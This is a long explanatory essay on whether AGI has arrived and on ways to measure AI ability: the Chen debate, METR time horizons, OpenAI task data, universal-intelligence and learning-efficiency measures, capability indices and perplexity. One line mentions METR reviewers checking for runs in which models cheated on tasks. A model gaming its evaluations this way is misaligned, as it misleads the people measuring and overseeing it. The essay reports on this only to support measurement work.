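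Chen also states the conclusion conditionally: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too". Someone who agrees with LeCun that people lack general intelligence can accept this claim and still deny that AGI exists.

Executives made similar claims in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, welcomed "the AGI era" and said it might have begun with Astra, the previous model or the next one, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition, and said that Astra met only one or two points of a ten-point definition. Days before the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI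 "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

### Does it matter how the machine does it?

Several critics of Chen and colleagues reject the comparison between judging people and judging machines. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, calls it a false symmetry. We don't fully know how human minds produce behavior, so we have no alternative to explaining that behavior by intelligence. But we built language models, and we know that they work by statistically predicting the next token, or piece of text. Vannacci thinks that this mechanism already explains what they do, and that establishing AGI would require behavior it couldn't fully explain.

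Saying that a model "predicts the next token" explains very little. A chess program always picks the move with the highest score, but that doesn't tell us why it wins. Similarly, to predict the next line of a new proof, a model has to find a line that works, and we would like to know how. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says that nobody has a detailed account of how these abilities emerged.

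Vannacci's standard would also be impossible for any machine to meet, because a machine's behavior always results from its mechanism, however clever the machine is. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, people would fail the same test, and it would be strange to conclude that they had never been intelligent.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better version of the objection in the comments on Daily Nous. A large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible conversation, could pass any typed test without being intelligent, so behavior alone can't define intelligence. Maudlin adds that good inferences use all the available evidence. We normally recognize fruit at a glance, but we should look more carefully if we know people have been making convincing fakes. Likewise, knowing that engineers built a system to produce humanlike text should affect what we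 conclude from its answers.

Both points are correct, but they don't show that current models lack intelligence. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10^300 possible exchanges of 100 words, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. No real system could store them all in a table, so a model that answers new questions well must be doing something else. Maudlin replies that the size of the table doesn't matter to the conceptual point, and that language models prove that an unintelligent system can be much smaller. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue.

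Maudlin's advice about evidence is more useful, because it gives a reason to rely on new problems: a model may have seen similar exam questions in training. One commenter on Leiter Reports argues that language models only interpolate, or fill in gaps between examples they have seen, but also says that most of what people do, including in science, is interpolation. The Riemann proof weakens this objection. It uses older ideas, as mathematicians' proofs do, but Claude couldn't have copied the missing steps from anyone. If that was interpolation, interpolation is enough to solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics.

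The philosopher Edward Feser has a more radical objection to the idea of thinking machines. In a 2013 article that builds on work by Saul Kripke and James Ross, he argues that thoughts can have an exact meaning but physical processes can't. Suppose a machine has only ever added numbers below 57. Its record fits both addition and "quaddition", an invented operation that gives the same answers for those numbers and 5 for all others. Feser holds that no physical fact about the machine settles which operation it is carrying out. Since a person who adds is definitely adding, he concludes that human thought can't be purely physical and that no computer really thinks.

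The argument applies to neurons as much as to chips, so anyone who thinks that brains produce thought by physical means has to reject one of its premises. Even if Feser is right that machines shouldn't be called intelligent, a machine that merely "quadds" could still outperform every accountant. His objection therefore leaves open whether machines are or will become human-level in the sense of performing as well as people.

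### One level or many?

The blog post *Turing cycles* objects to the question Chen and colleagues ask. It argues that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag" of related abilities, so AI has reached it in one sense and not in another. The post also warns that the term AGI suggests the robots of science fiction, even to readers who have been told that it doesn't mean superintelligence.

Mental abilities are correlated in people, and scores on different benchmarks are correlated in AI models, which could be used to defend a single level. But these correlations let us rank people against people and models against models, not a model against a person. Someone who could contribute the crucial steps of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could almost certainly count the regions in a drawing. We can't make the same prediction about a model, so a single level is much less informative about models than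 about people.

The choice of abilities can also change in the middle of an argument. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, notices that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks people can do, but then call it anthropocentric to require a body. Motor control is one of the things people's brains do. Most definitions of AGI avoid the problem by covering only tasks that need no body, which is reasonable if we say so at the start.

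A commenter on Leiter Reports complains that models have far more memory, data and energy than any person, and suggests comparing them with people who have the same energy and space. This would be a good measure of efficiency, but it wouldn't show whether a model can do a job for a company, because the company can buy the electricity the model needs.

### Memory and learning on the job

Critics often say that language models can't get better at a job by doing it, as people do. Will Conner, also on Daily Nous, suggests that general intelligence requires a system to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively. Chen and colleagues reply that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, since an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it only responded when asked.

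Researchers have now tested something close to what Conner describes. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with a setup that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. It also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

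Memory therefore made a very large difference, as the objection predicts, but software around the model could supply it. The higher score, which some critics treat as less genuine, is better for judging what Astra can do, since people also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The lower score is better for comparing models under identical conditions.

Models read vastly more text than a child ever hears, and critics take this as a sign that they learn badly. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who reached it in one. This is true of chess, but someone who learns slowly will struggle in a job that keeps changing. The ARC-AGI-3 result is a better reply because it shows that a model can pick up new rules quickly after its long training.

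But the games have fixed rules and are short compared with a job. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that the test's organizers don't regard a top score as proof of AGI, because the games lack the open-ended complexity of the real world. A new employee spends months learning which customers pay late and which colleague knows how the old database works. Learning a game quickly is some evidence that a model could do this too, but remembering hundreds of such details and noticing when they go out of date is a different task.

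### What the two sides should predict

If Chen and Marcus agreed about every score that Astra has received and that its successors will receive, they would disagree only about the meaning of "AGI". Their dispute is about more than a word only if "AGI has arrived" implies something that "AGI has not arrived" doesn't.

One way to tell whether models have a broad ability or a large collection of separately trained skills may be to give them tests that nobody has prepared them for. If they have a broad ability, they should usually match educated adults on new cognitive tasks at the first attempt. If they have separate skills, they should often do badly at first and improve after companies start training for the task. So far, Claude's contribution to the Riemann proof supports the first view, and the visual tests support the second. A commenter on Leiter Reports predicted in early 2026 that models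 would overcome the labeling problem within one to three years. If they do, it will matter whether they also improve at visual tasks that nobody has thought of yet.

Another possible standard comes from OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Companies should be able to hand most jobs to such a system without keeping a person to catch its mistakes. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. These scores suggest that Astra would still need supervision, but we can't tell how far it is from human level without office workers' scores on the same tasks.

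Small error rates matter more in long tasks than in exams. Rojas points out that a model that is right 96 to 98% of the time can still fail most long tasks. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time, its errors are independent and nobody corrects them, it will fail a 23-step task slightly more often than it succeeds. A model that checks its own work can do much better, so the two sides should also disagree about how often models notice their mistakes.

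An employer could settle the question about learning by giving a model and several new hires the same job for three months, with the same documents and feedback, and comparing how much each improves. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn what people can learn, as efficiently as they can. A model that meets this definition should improve about as much as the new hires do.

Chen and colleagues don't count profitability, efficiency or autonomy as part of intelligence, so they could lose the bets about work and learning speed without changing their minds. Their claim is coherent but weaker than it sounds. Even if we accept that AGI has arrived in their sense, we still don't know whether AI can replace an office worker or an AI researcher. We wouldn't know if we rejected their claim, either, since a model that miscounts coffee mugs might still be very good at designing experiments and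 writing the code to run them.

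## Human working time as a measure of AI ability

The tasks in an AI researcher's job can take from ten minutes to several weeks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses this variation in length to compare AI with people. It measures how long skilled people need for each of many tasks, then works out the task length at which an AI fails half the tasks, which is called the AI's 50% time horizon.

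### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires people with relevant skills, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, because 2 is the square root of 1 × 4. METR relies on estimates for tasks without reliable human times.

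The AI then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes people, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the predicted chance of success is one half for any β. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of t, so going from one minute to two lowers the log-odds of success by as much as going from one day to two.

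Suppose an AI completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 4. Each time task length quadruples, the odds fall by a factor of four, so β is 1. The 50% horizon is an hour and the 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

Real results don't line up so neatly, so METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the horizon at any success rate p:

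Horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, this is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For OpenAI's GPT-5, METR reported a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, figures that tdo (2025) quotes in *tdko's Shortform*. They imply a β of about 0.81, and a curve like this:

| Time a skilled person needs | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
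| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The 80% horizon is much shorter because GPT-5 also fails at a fair number of short tasks. The flatter the curve, the shorter tasks have to be before failures become rare. The 80% horizon would be half the 50% horizon if β were 2, and a sixteenth of it if β were 0.5.

Both horizons come from the same curve, so they aren't independent measurements. If a model gets better at very long tasks and nothing else, the fitted curve becomes flatter and the 80% horizon can fall. At 99%, the formula would give GPT-5 a horizon of about 30 seconds, but METR doesn't think its tasks can support that figure. METR would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of a mistake, no model could reach 99% at any length.

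### From one hour to 27 hours

The longest horizons have grown quickly since METR introduced the measure in March 2025.

| METR's estimate | Model | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 1 hour |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models | Up to 27 hours |

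*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) gives the latest estimate of the doubling time, 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. METR originally estimated seven months, or a little more than threefold growth a year.

The choice of tasks affects the trend. When METR enlarged its task set for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The 27-hour figure comes from another new, harder set. METR measured the first and last rows of the table on different tasks, so the doubling time of about four months that they imply may partly reflect the change in tasks.

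Individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6 it ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The intervals are wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge these models. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 in the range that mattered at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon significantly. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

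Longer tasks are expensive to time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people complete each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. The lengths of long tasks are therefore more often guessed, as Cotra, who works at METR, points out. If the guesses are too high, recent models have shorter time horizons and progress has been slower than METR reports.

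Cotra's forecasts show how a noisy estimate can mislead. In January 2026, her median guess for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. After METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 in February, she wrote that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative". The November estimate for public models was 27 hours, close to her original guess, though it was based on different tasks.

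### What a 27-hour horizon does not mean

METR's *Time horizon limitations* (January 2026), by Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, lists common misreadings.

A model's 27-hour horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long the model works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write code in one go where a person would revise it repeatedly.

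A company also can't hand over every task that takes its staff less than 27 hours, because the model fails half the tasks at that length and some of the shorter ones too. Kwa points out that some work isn't worth automating below a success rate of 98%, especially if mistakes would be costly and hard to spot. Doubling the horizon may not halve the work left for people either, because an AI that needs half as many corrections may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to correct. Estimating how much a given horizon speeds up research requires data on how long people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking. METR drew on other evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

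The task also has to be a single piece of work. Solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task in METR's sense is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

A horizon measured on one kind of work also does not apply to other kinds. In 2025, METR used the same method in other areas and found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

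If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow from 27 hours to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, in the autumn of 2027. On the older, slower trend, they would reach that length in 2030. METR's tasks are all self-contained, but people rarely spend a month on a task without talking to anyone. Kwa notes that it is therefore unclear whether an AI with a very long horizon could do a person's job alone or would need the usual feedback from a manager.

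### Unrealistic tasks and unrepresentative people

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further than Kwa and argues that the measure shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. One reason is that METR's tasks are unlike real work, as METR acknowledges. A computer scores them, so they need a definite right answer. The AI doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and can usually recover from a mistake, unlike a worker who deletes the wrong customer records.

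Witkin is right that this makes AI look more capable than it would be in most jobs. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. In a March 2026 study summarized in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

METR's November update also covers less clearly defined tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

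Unrealistic tasks could still show a realistic trend, because an AI that gets much better at them will probably get better at real work too. This inference is weaker if developers train the AI only on those tasks. Most of the 14 long tasks in *How to game the METR plot* were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning problems, which AI companies deliberately train their models to solve. Kwa concedes that companies can turn any task that can be scored automatically into training material. Horizons on automatically scored tasks may therefore be growing faster than on work that only a person can judge.

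Witkin also complains that METR timed a small group of its staff's peers. The people it hires have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results under different assumptions about these people. An error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because timing slower people makes all tasks look longer and so raises the horizons of old and new models alike. The trend would be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check without more data.

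This answers the complaint about the trend but not the one about whether AI has caught up with people. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines the horizon differently, as the task length at which an AI's success rate falls below that of people. On METR's data, Claude had practically caught up with people at every length, which produced the absurd number in the title. If people with better incentives had done twice as well on the longest tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon would have been 36 minutes. That change would move the projected date for reaching human level only from early to late 2026.

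How long a task takes a person depends on their knowledge of the project as well as their skill. METR compares AI with newcomers, such as a freelancer who has never seen the code. A repair that takes the freelancer two hours might take the person who wrote the code fifteen minutes. If people who know a project are ten times faster, a 27-hour horizon corresponds to 2.7 hours of their work. The comparison with newcomers is fair when the AI is also seeing the code for the first time, but a company choosing between an AI and its own engineer for a task needs to know how long that engineer would take.

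### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies have begun to publish data on the tasks their own staff give to AI. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, a November 2026 essay by Naam, uses these data to argue that METR's chart and forecasts based on it are badly misleading about real work. Naam calculates that AI completes 80% of tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools, and the Google figure is based on a Google DeepMind report from October 2026. Extending METR's results to current models gives task lengths, at the same 80% success rate, that are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's.

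OpenAI published its first data in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and more in a November post with the same title. An AI system examined researchers' sessions with coding agents and judged whether each task succeeded. OpenAI then grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need. The November post gives success rates for two of these groups. METR's formula converts these rates into rough horizons if we assume every task in a group would take a person the time at the middle of that group's range.

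| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The 80% horizons are especially rough because they are far outside the range of these two groups, although the October one happens to agree with Naam's adjusted figure. The table helps explain why people can look at the same data and disagree about progress. Over seven months, agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly grew.

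OpenAI's 50% horizon is still about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours, so Naam is right that we can't read METR's number as the length of task that AI can do inside a company. Much of the gap may exist because newcomers to a project take longer than people who know it. Naam mentions an estimate that newcomers can take up to ten times as long, which would account for most of the gap if OpenAI's time estimates are for its own researchers.

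Researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, and OpenAI reports that they have been choosing more complex ones. If the four-hour tasks of October were harder than those of March, the success rates understate the improvement. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, and didn't test how often a human colleague would complete the same requests. A colleague who gets a vague request would probably ask a question. In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

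Evidence from outside these companies supports Naam's doubts about benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

If real work follows METR's trend, Naam's 33-fold gap might amount to a delay of only 18 months, the time needed for about five doublings. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, and OpenAI's figures at 80% success also suggest this. The length of the delay depends on whether agents become more reliable, which is a different kind of progress from completing longer tasks half the time.

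### When human time is a poor guide to difficulty

Human working time ranks tasks by how difficult they are for people. It also partly predicts how difficult they are for AI, because longer tasks usually have more steps that can go wrong. Suppose this were the only reason AI failed, and each minute of human work carried the same risk of failure. GPT-5, which completes half of the tasks that take people 137 minutes, would then complete a quarter of those that take twice as long and 9% of those that take eight hours. Its 80% horizon would be 44 minutes. METR's curve gives an 80% horizon of 25 minutes and a 26% success rate on eight-hour tasks.

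GPT-5 was therefore worse at short tasks and better at long ones than we would expect if only length mattered. METR's results for tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours show why. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. Because these tasks are similar in length, something else must have affected whether GPT-5 succeeded.

Success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that the agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 43% of those that involved building research infrastructure. A person might spend all afternoon monitoring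 a training run simply because the run lasts that long.

Another factor is whether the AI can check its own work. In MirrorCode, a test by METR and Epoch AI, a model has to write a program that behaves the same way as an existing one. Models have reproduced programs that would take people weeks, including one with 16,000 lines of code. METR suspects this is partly because the original program is an exact standard to check against, or because companies train models on similar tasks. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used GPT-5.4 to grade METR's own tasks on about 25 features, and also found that a checkable specification helps. Even so, 8 of MirrorCode's 25 programs were not fully reproduced by any model, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*.

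Outside METR's tasks, a task's length sometimes predicts very little about whether AI will succeed at it. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI's answers to thousands of tasks from across the labor market. Success rates changed fairly little with task length, and newer models improved on short and long tasks together, like a rising tide. If success had fallen steeply with length, AI would have arrived in each job like a crashing wave, failing at most tasks of a certain length and soon afterward succeeding at most of them.

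A single horizon can be misleading when the curve is flat. Suppose an AI's success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 50% to 55%. If the slope β is 1, its 50% horizon grows from 60 minutes to 73. If β is 0.1, the same improvement raises the horizon to more than seven hours. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks can show which of two models is better but not how many times better. Measuring in hours doesn't remove this problem, because an hour of human work isn't a fixed amount of difficulty for a machine. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's newer "expenditure horizon", which compares costs instead of hours but still uses people as the standard.

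## Measures that do not take people as the standard

METR's time horizons depend on whom METR hires to do the tasks, and a percentile depends on who took the test. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by measuring intelligence, or progress in AI, on a scale that doesn't use human performance as its unit. But people still choose the tasks, the text or the programming language used to compute the score, and a different choice can change which system ranks higher.

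### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned their 2007 definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every computable environment μ

Here π is the agent, which can be a person, a program or anything else that acts. An environment μ is anything a computer could simulate that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze with food at the end. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more.

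Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. Agent A earns 0.9 in the simplest environment and 0.1 in each of the others, while agent B earns 0.5 in the simplest and the full reward of 1 in each of the others. A scores 0.116 and B scores 0.095, so A counts as more intelligent, although B does better in two of the three environments.

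If the formula weighted all environments equally, agents would score about the same, as in the No Free Lunch theorems. Giving simple environments more weight avoids this and rewards agents that look for regularities. But a program for the rules of chess probably takes thousands of bits, so skill at chess adds practically nothing to the total unless it comes with skill in simpler environments.

Nobody can calculate the score of a real agent, because there are infinitely many environments and K is not computable even for one of them. To be sure that a 500-bit program is the shortest one that describes an environment, we would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which ones do.

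K also depends on the reference machine, the idealized computer that runs the programs. Choosing this machine amounts to choosing a programming language. If the language gained a five-bit command meaning "simulate chess", the weight of chess would jump from almost nothing to 1/32, and Deep Blue would rank among the most intelligent agents in existence. Switching languages can only change program lengths by a limited amount, because a translator between the two languages has a fixed length. But each extra bit halves the weight, so a translator of a few thousand bits is long enough to reverse almost any ranking. We would presumably choose a language that seems natural to us, so the measure would still depend partly on a human standard.

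Goldfeder and colleagues have a different reason for rejecting the definition. They argue that no system with finite resources could do well in so many environments. This is a good objection to universal intelligence as a goal for engineers, but we can use a scale without expecting anything to reach the top of it. The formula's main weakness as a measure is that we can't use it to score anything, as Legg and Hutter acknowledged when they wrote that an effective test would have to overcome "various practical challenges". But they did show that we can define intelligence precisely without mentioning people.

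### Learning efficiency

Chollet's 2019 definition is about how economically a system gains its skills. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how hard it was to generalize from that experience. For a system that reaches a given level of skill, a simplified version is:

Efficiency = generalization difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

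Suppose two programs play a new card game equally well, and the generalization difficulty is 60 bits for both. The first began with 10 bits of knowledge about the game and got 20 more from practice, so its efficiency is 60/(10 + 20), or 2. The second began with 200 bits of strategy from its programmers and got 400 more from practice, so its efficiency is 60/(200 + 400), or 0.1. Chollet would call the first program far more intelligent, even though their skill is the same. Anyone with enough data and expert advice can build a program that is skilled at a particular task, which is roughly how IBM made Deep Blue.

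Chollet also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so his exact quantities are no easier to compute than K. His practical substitute is the ARC-AGI tests. In the original version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, "before" and "after", and the solver has to infer the rule, such as filling in the hole in every closed shape, and apply it to a new grid. Chollet tried to limit the prior knowledge a solver needs to ideas that people acquire very early in life, such as objects, counting, simple geometry and the pursuit of goals. This makes the comparison between people and machines fair, but the list of ideas comes from human psychology.

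The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, is closer to the definition because it measures how many actions a player needs to master an unexplained game. The test's makers score a model by comparing its actions with those of human players, so GPT-6 Astra's best score, 99.9%, is not an absolute measurement of learning. Without human figures, we wouldn't know whether a model that finished a game in 300 actions was fast.

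The test also measures only part of Chollet's denominator, because it counts what a model does during a game but not the text, code and practice problems it learned from beforehand. Astra may therefore learn new games efficiently but have needed an enormous amount of experience to become able to do so. People's ability to learn also depends on prior experience, in childhood and over several hundred million years of evolution, and nobody knows how to compare this with a model's training. What happens after training is usually what matters to an employer, but a scientist comparing learning methods needs to consider the training too.

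Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which also focuses on learning. They define SAI as intelligence that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and that can fill in the gaps where people have no skill. They would measure progress by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, which they think avoids the ever-growing list of tasks needed to test what a system can already do.

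But SAI also needs a list of tasks. One system might learn to read X-rays in an hour and to negotiate leases in a month, while another does the reverse. To say which adapts faster overall, someone has to decide how much each task matters. They also have to decide how to measure speed. A system that learns a task in two days on a thousand chips takes fewer days than one that needs two weeks on a single chip, but it uses far more chip time.

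It isn't clear who should decide which tasks are important. Goldfeder and colleagues compare AI development to a market, in which buyers will neglect systems that are too expensive or unreliable for the work they care about. If buyers decide, tasks count in proportion to what someone will pay for them. But some work that takes intelligence has no clear price, a difficulty that Morris and colleagues also found in OpenAI's charter. A committee of scientists would produce a different list. The part about gaps in human skill is even harder to specify, because nobody can list every useful thing that people can't do. So people still have to choose the tasks for SAI, even though they aren't its model of general intelligence.

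### Scales fitted to AI results

Another approach is to let the machines' own results determine the scale. Psychologists developed item response theory to compare people who have taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a common form of it, in which the chance that a model answers a question correctly is:

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. METR's curve is a special case in which a task's difficulty is the logarithm of the time people need for it. The general method doesn't require timing people, because a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that together best fit the results.

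Suppose model A scores 50% on an old test and model B scores 73%. On a newer test, B scores 50% and model C scores 73%. If both tests have a discrimination of 1, B is one unit above A, C is one unit above B, and the newer test is one unit harder than the older one. A and C never took the same test, but we can predict that C would score 88% on the old test and A would score 27% on the new one.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this idea to many benchmarks at once. By linking tests in an overlapping chain, it can compare GPT-4 with the models of late 2026. No single test can do this, because early models score close to zero on a hard test and later ones all score close to 100%.

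The index works well for ranking, which does not depend on its units. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 held first place for about a year, that the lead then changed hands 17 times from February 2024, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

The size of the gap between two models depends on the choice of scale. Epoch AI at first reported that the best models were improving by about 0.6 units a year, which was also the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. It now sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. Like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, this change keeps the relative sizes of the gaps the same. Other changes stretch some gaps more than others. If we replace every ability θ with e^θ and every difficulty b with e^b, and rewrite the formula to match, every predicted score stays exactly the same, so we can't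 use the test results to determine which scale is right. But three models that were evenly spaced at 0, 1 and 2 are now at 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and steady progress has become accelerating progress.

On Anthropic's internal version of the index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and an unreleased model from November 2026 scored 186.3, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The difference of 6.9 points has no fixed meaning outside the index. On a benchmark where 10 points raise a model's score from 50% to 73%, 6.9 points would raise it from 50% to 67%. On a more discriminating benchmark, where 10 points raise the score from 50% to 95%, 6.9 points would raise it to 88%. The difference also doesn't measure how much more useful the new model would be to a hospital or a software company.

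People also choose which benchmarks go into an index. Epoch AI warns that the three measures on which it found faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and companies have trained their models hardest. An index built from tests of drawing or negotiation might rank the same models differently. We also cannot simply add people to the scale afterward. When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried this, its average people ranked above its experts.

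### Perplexity as a speed limit

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. For the first limit, they would have to show that they could still monitor what their models were doing. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as a measure, alongside other evaluations.

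Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and, before each token, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a passage has three tokens, and the model gave the actual tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm, here about 1.39 with natural logarithms, and call it log-perplexity or loss.

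Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for the measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published figures that the company had kept secret. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. 机器之心 reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. OpenAI doesn't state the base of its logarithms. If they are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for Astra.

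Models gained new abilities over the course of this seemingly modest improvement. Pachocki writes that they began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki also expects perplexity to remain informative when today's benchmarks are obsolete. Developers can measure it before they have trained a model to do any particular job.

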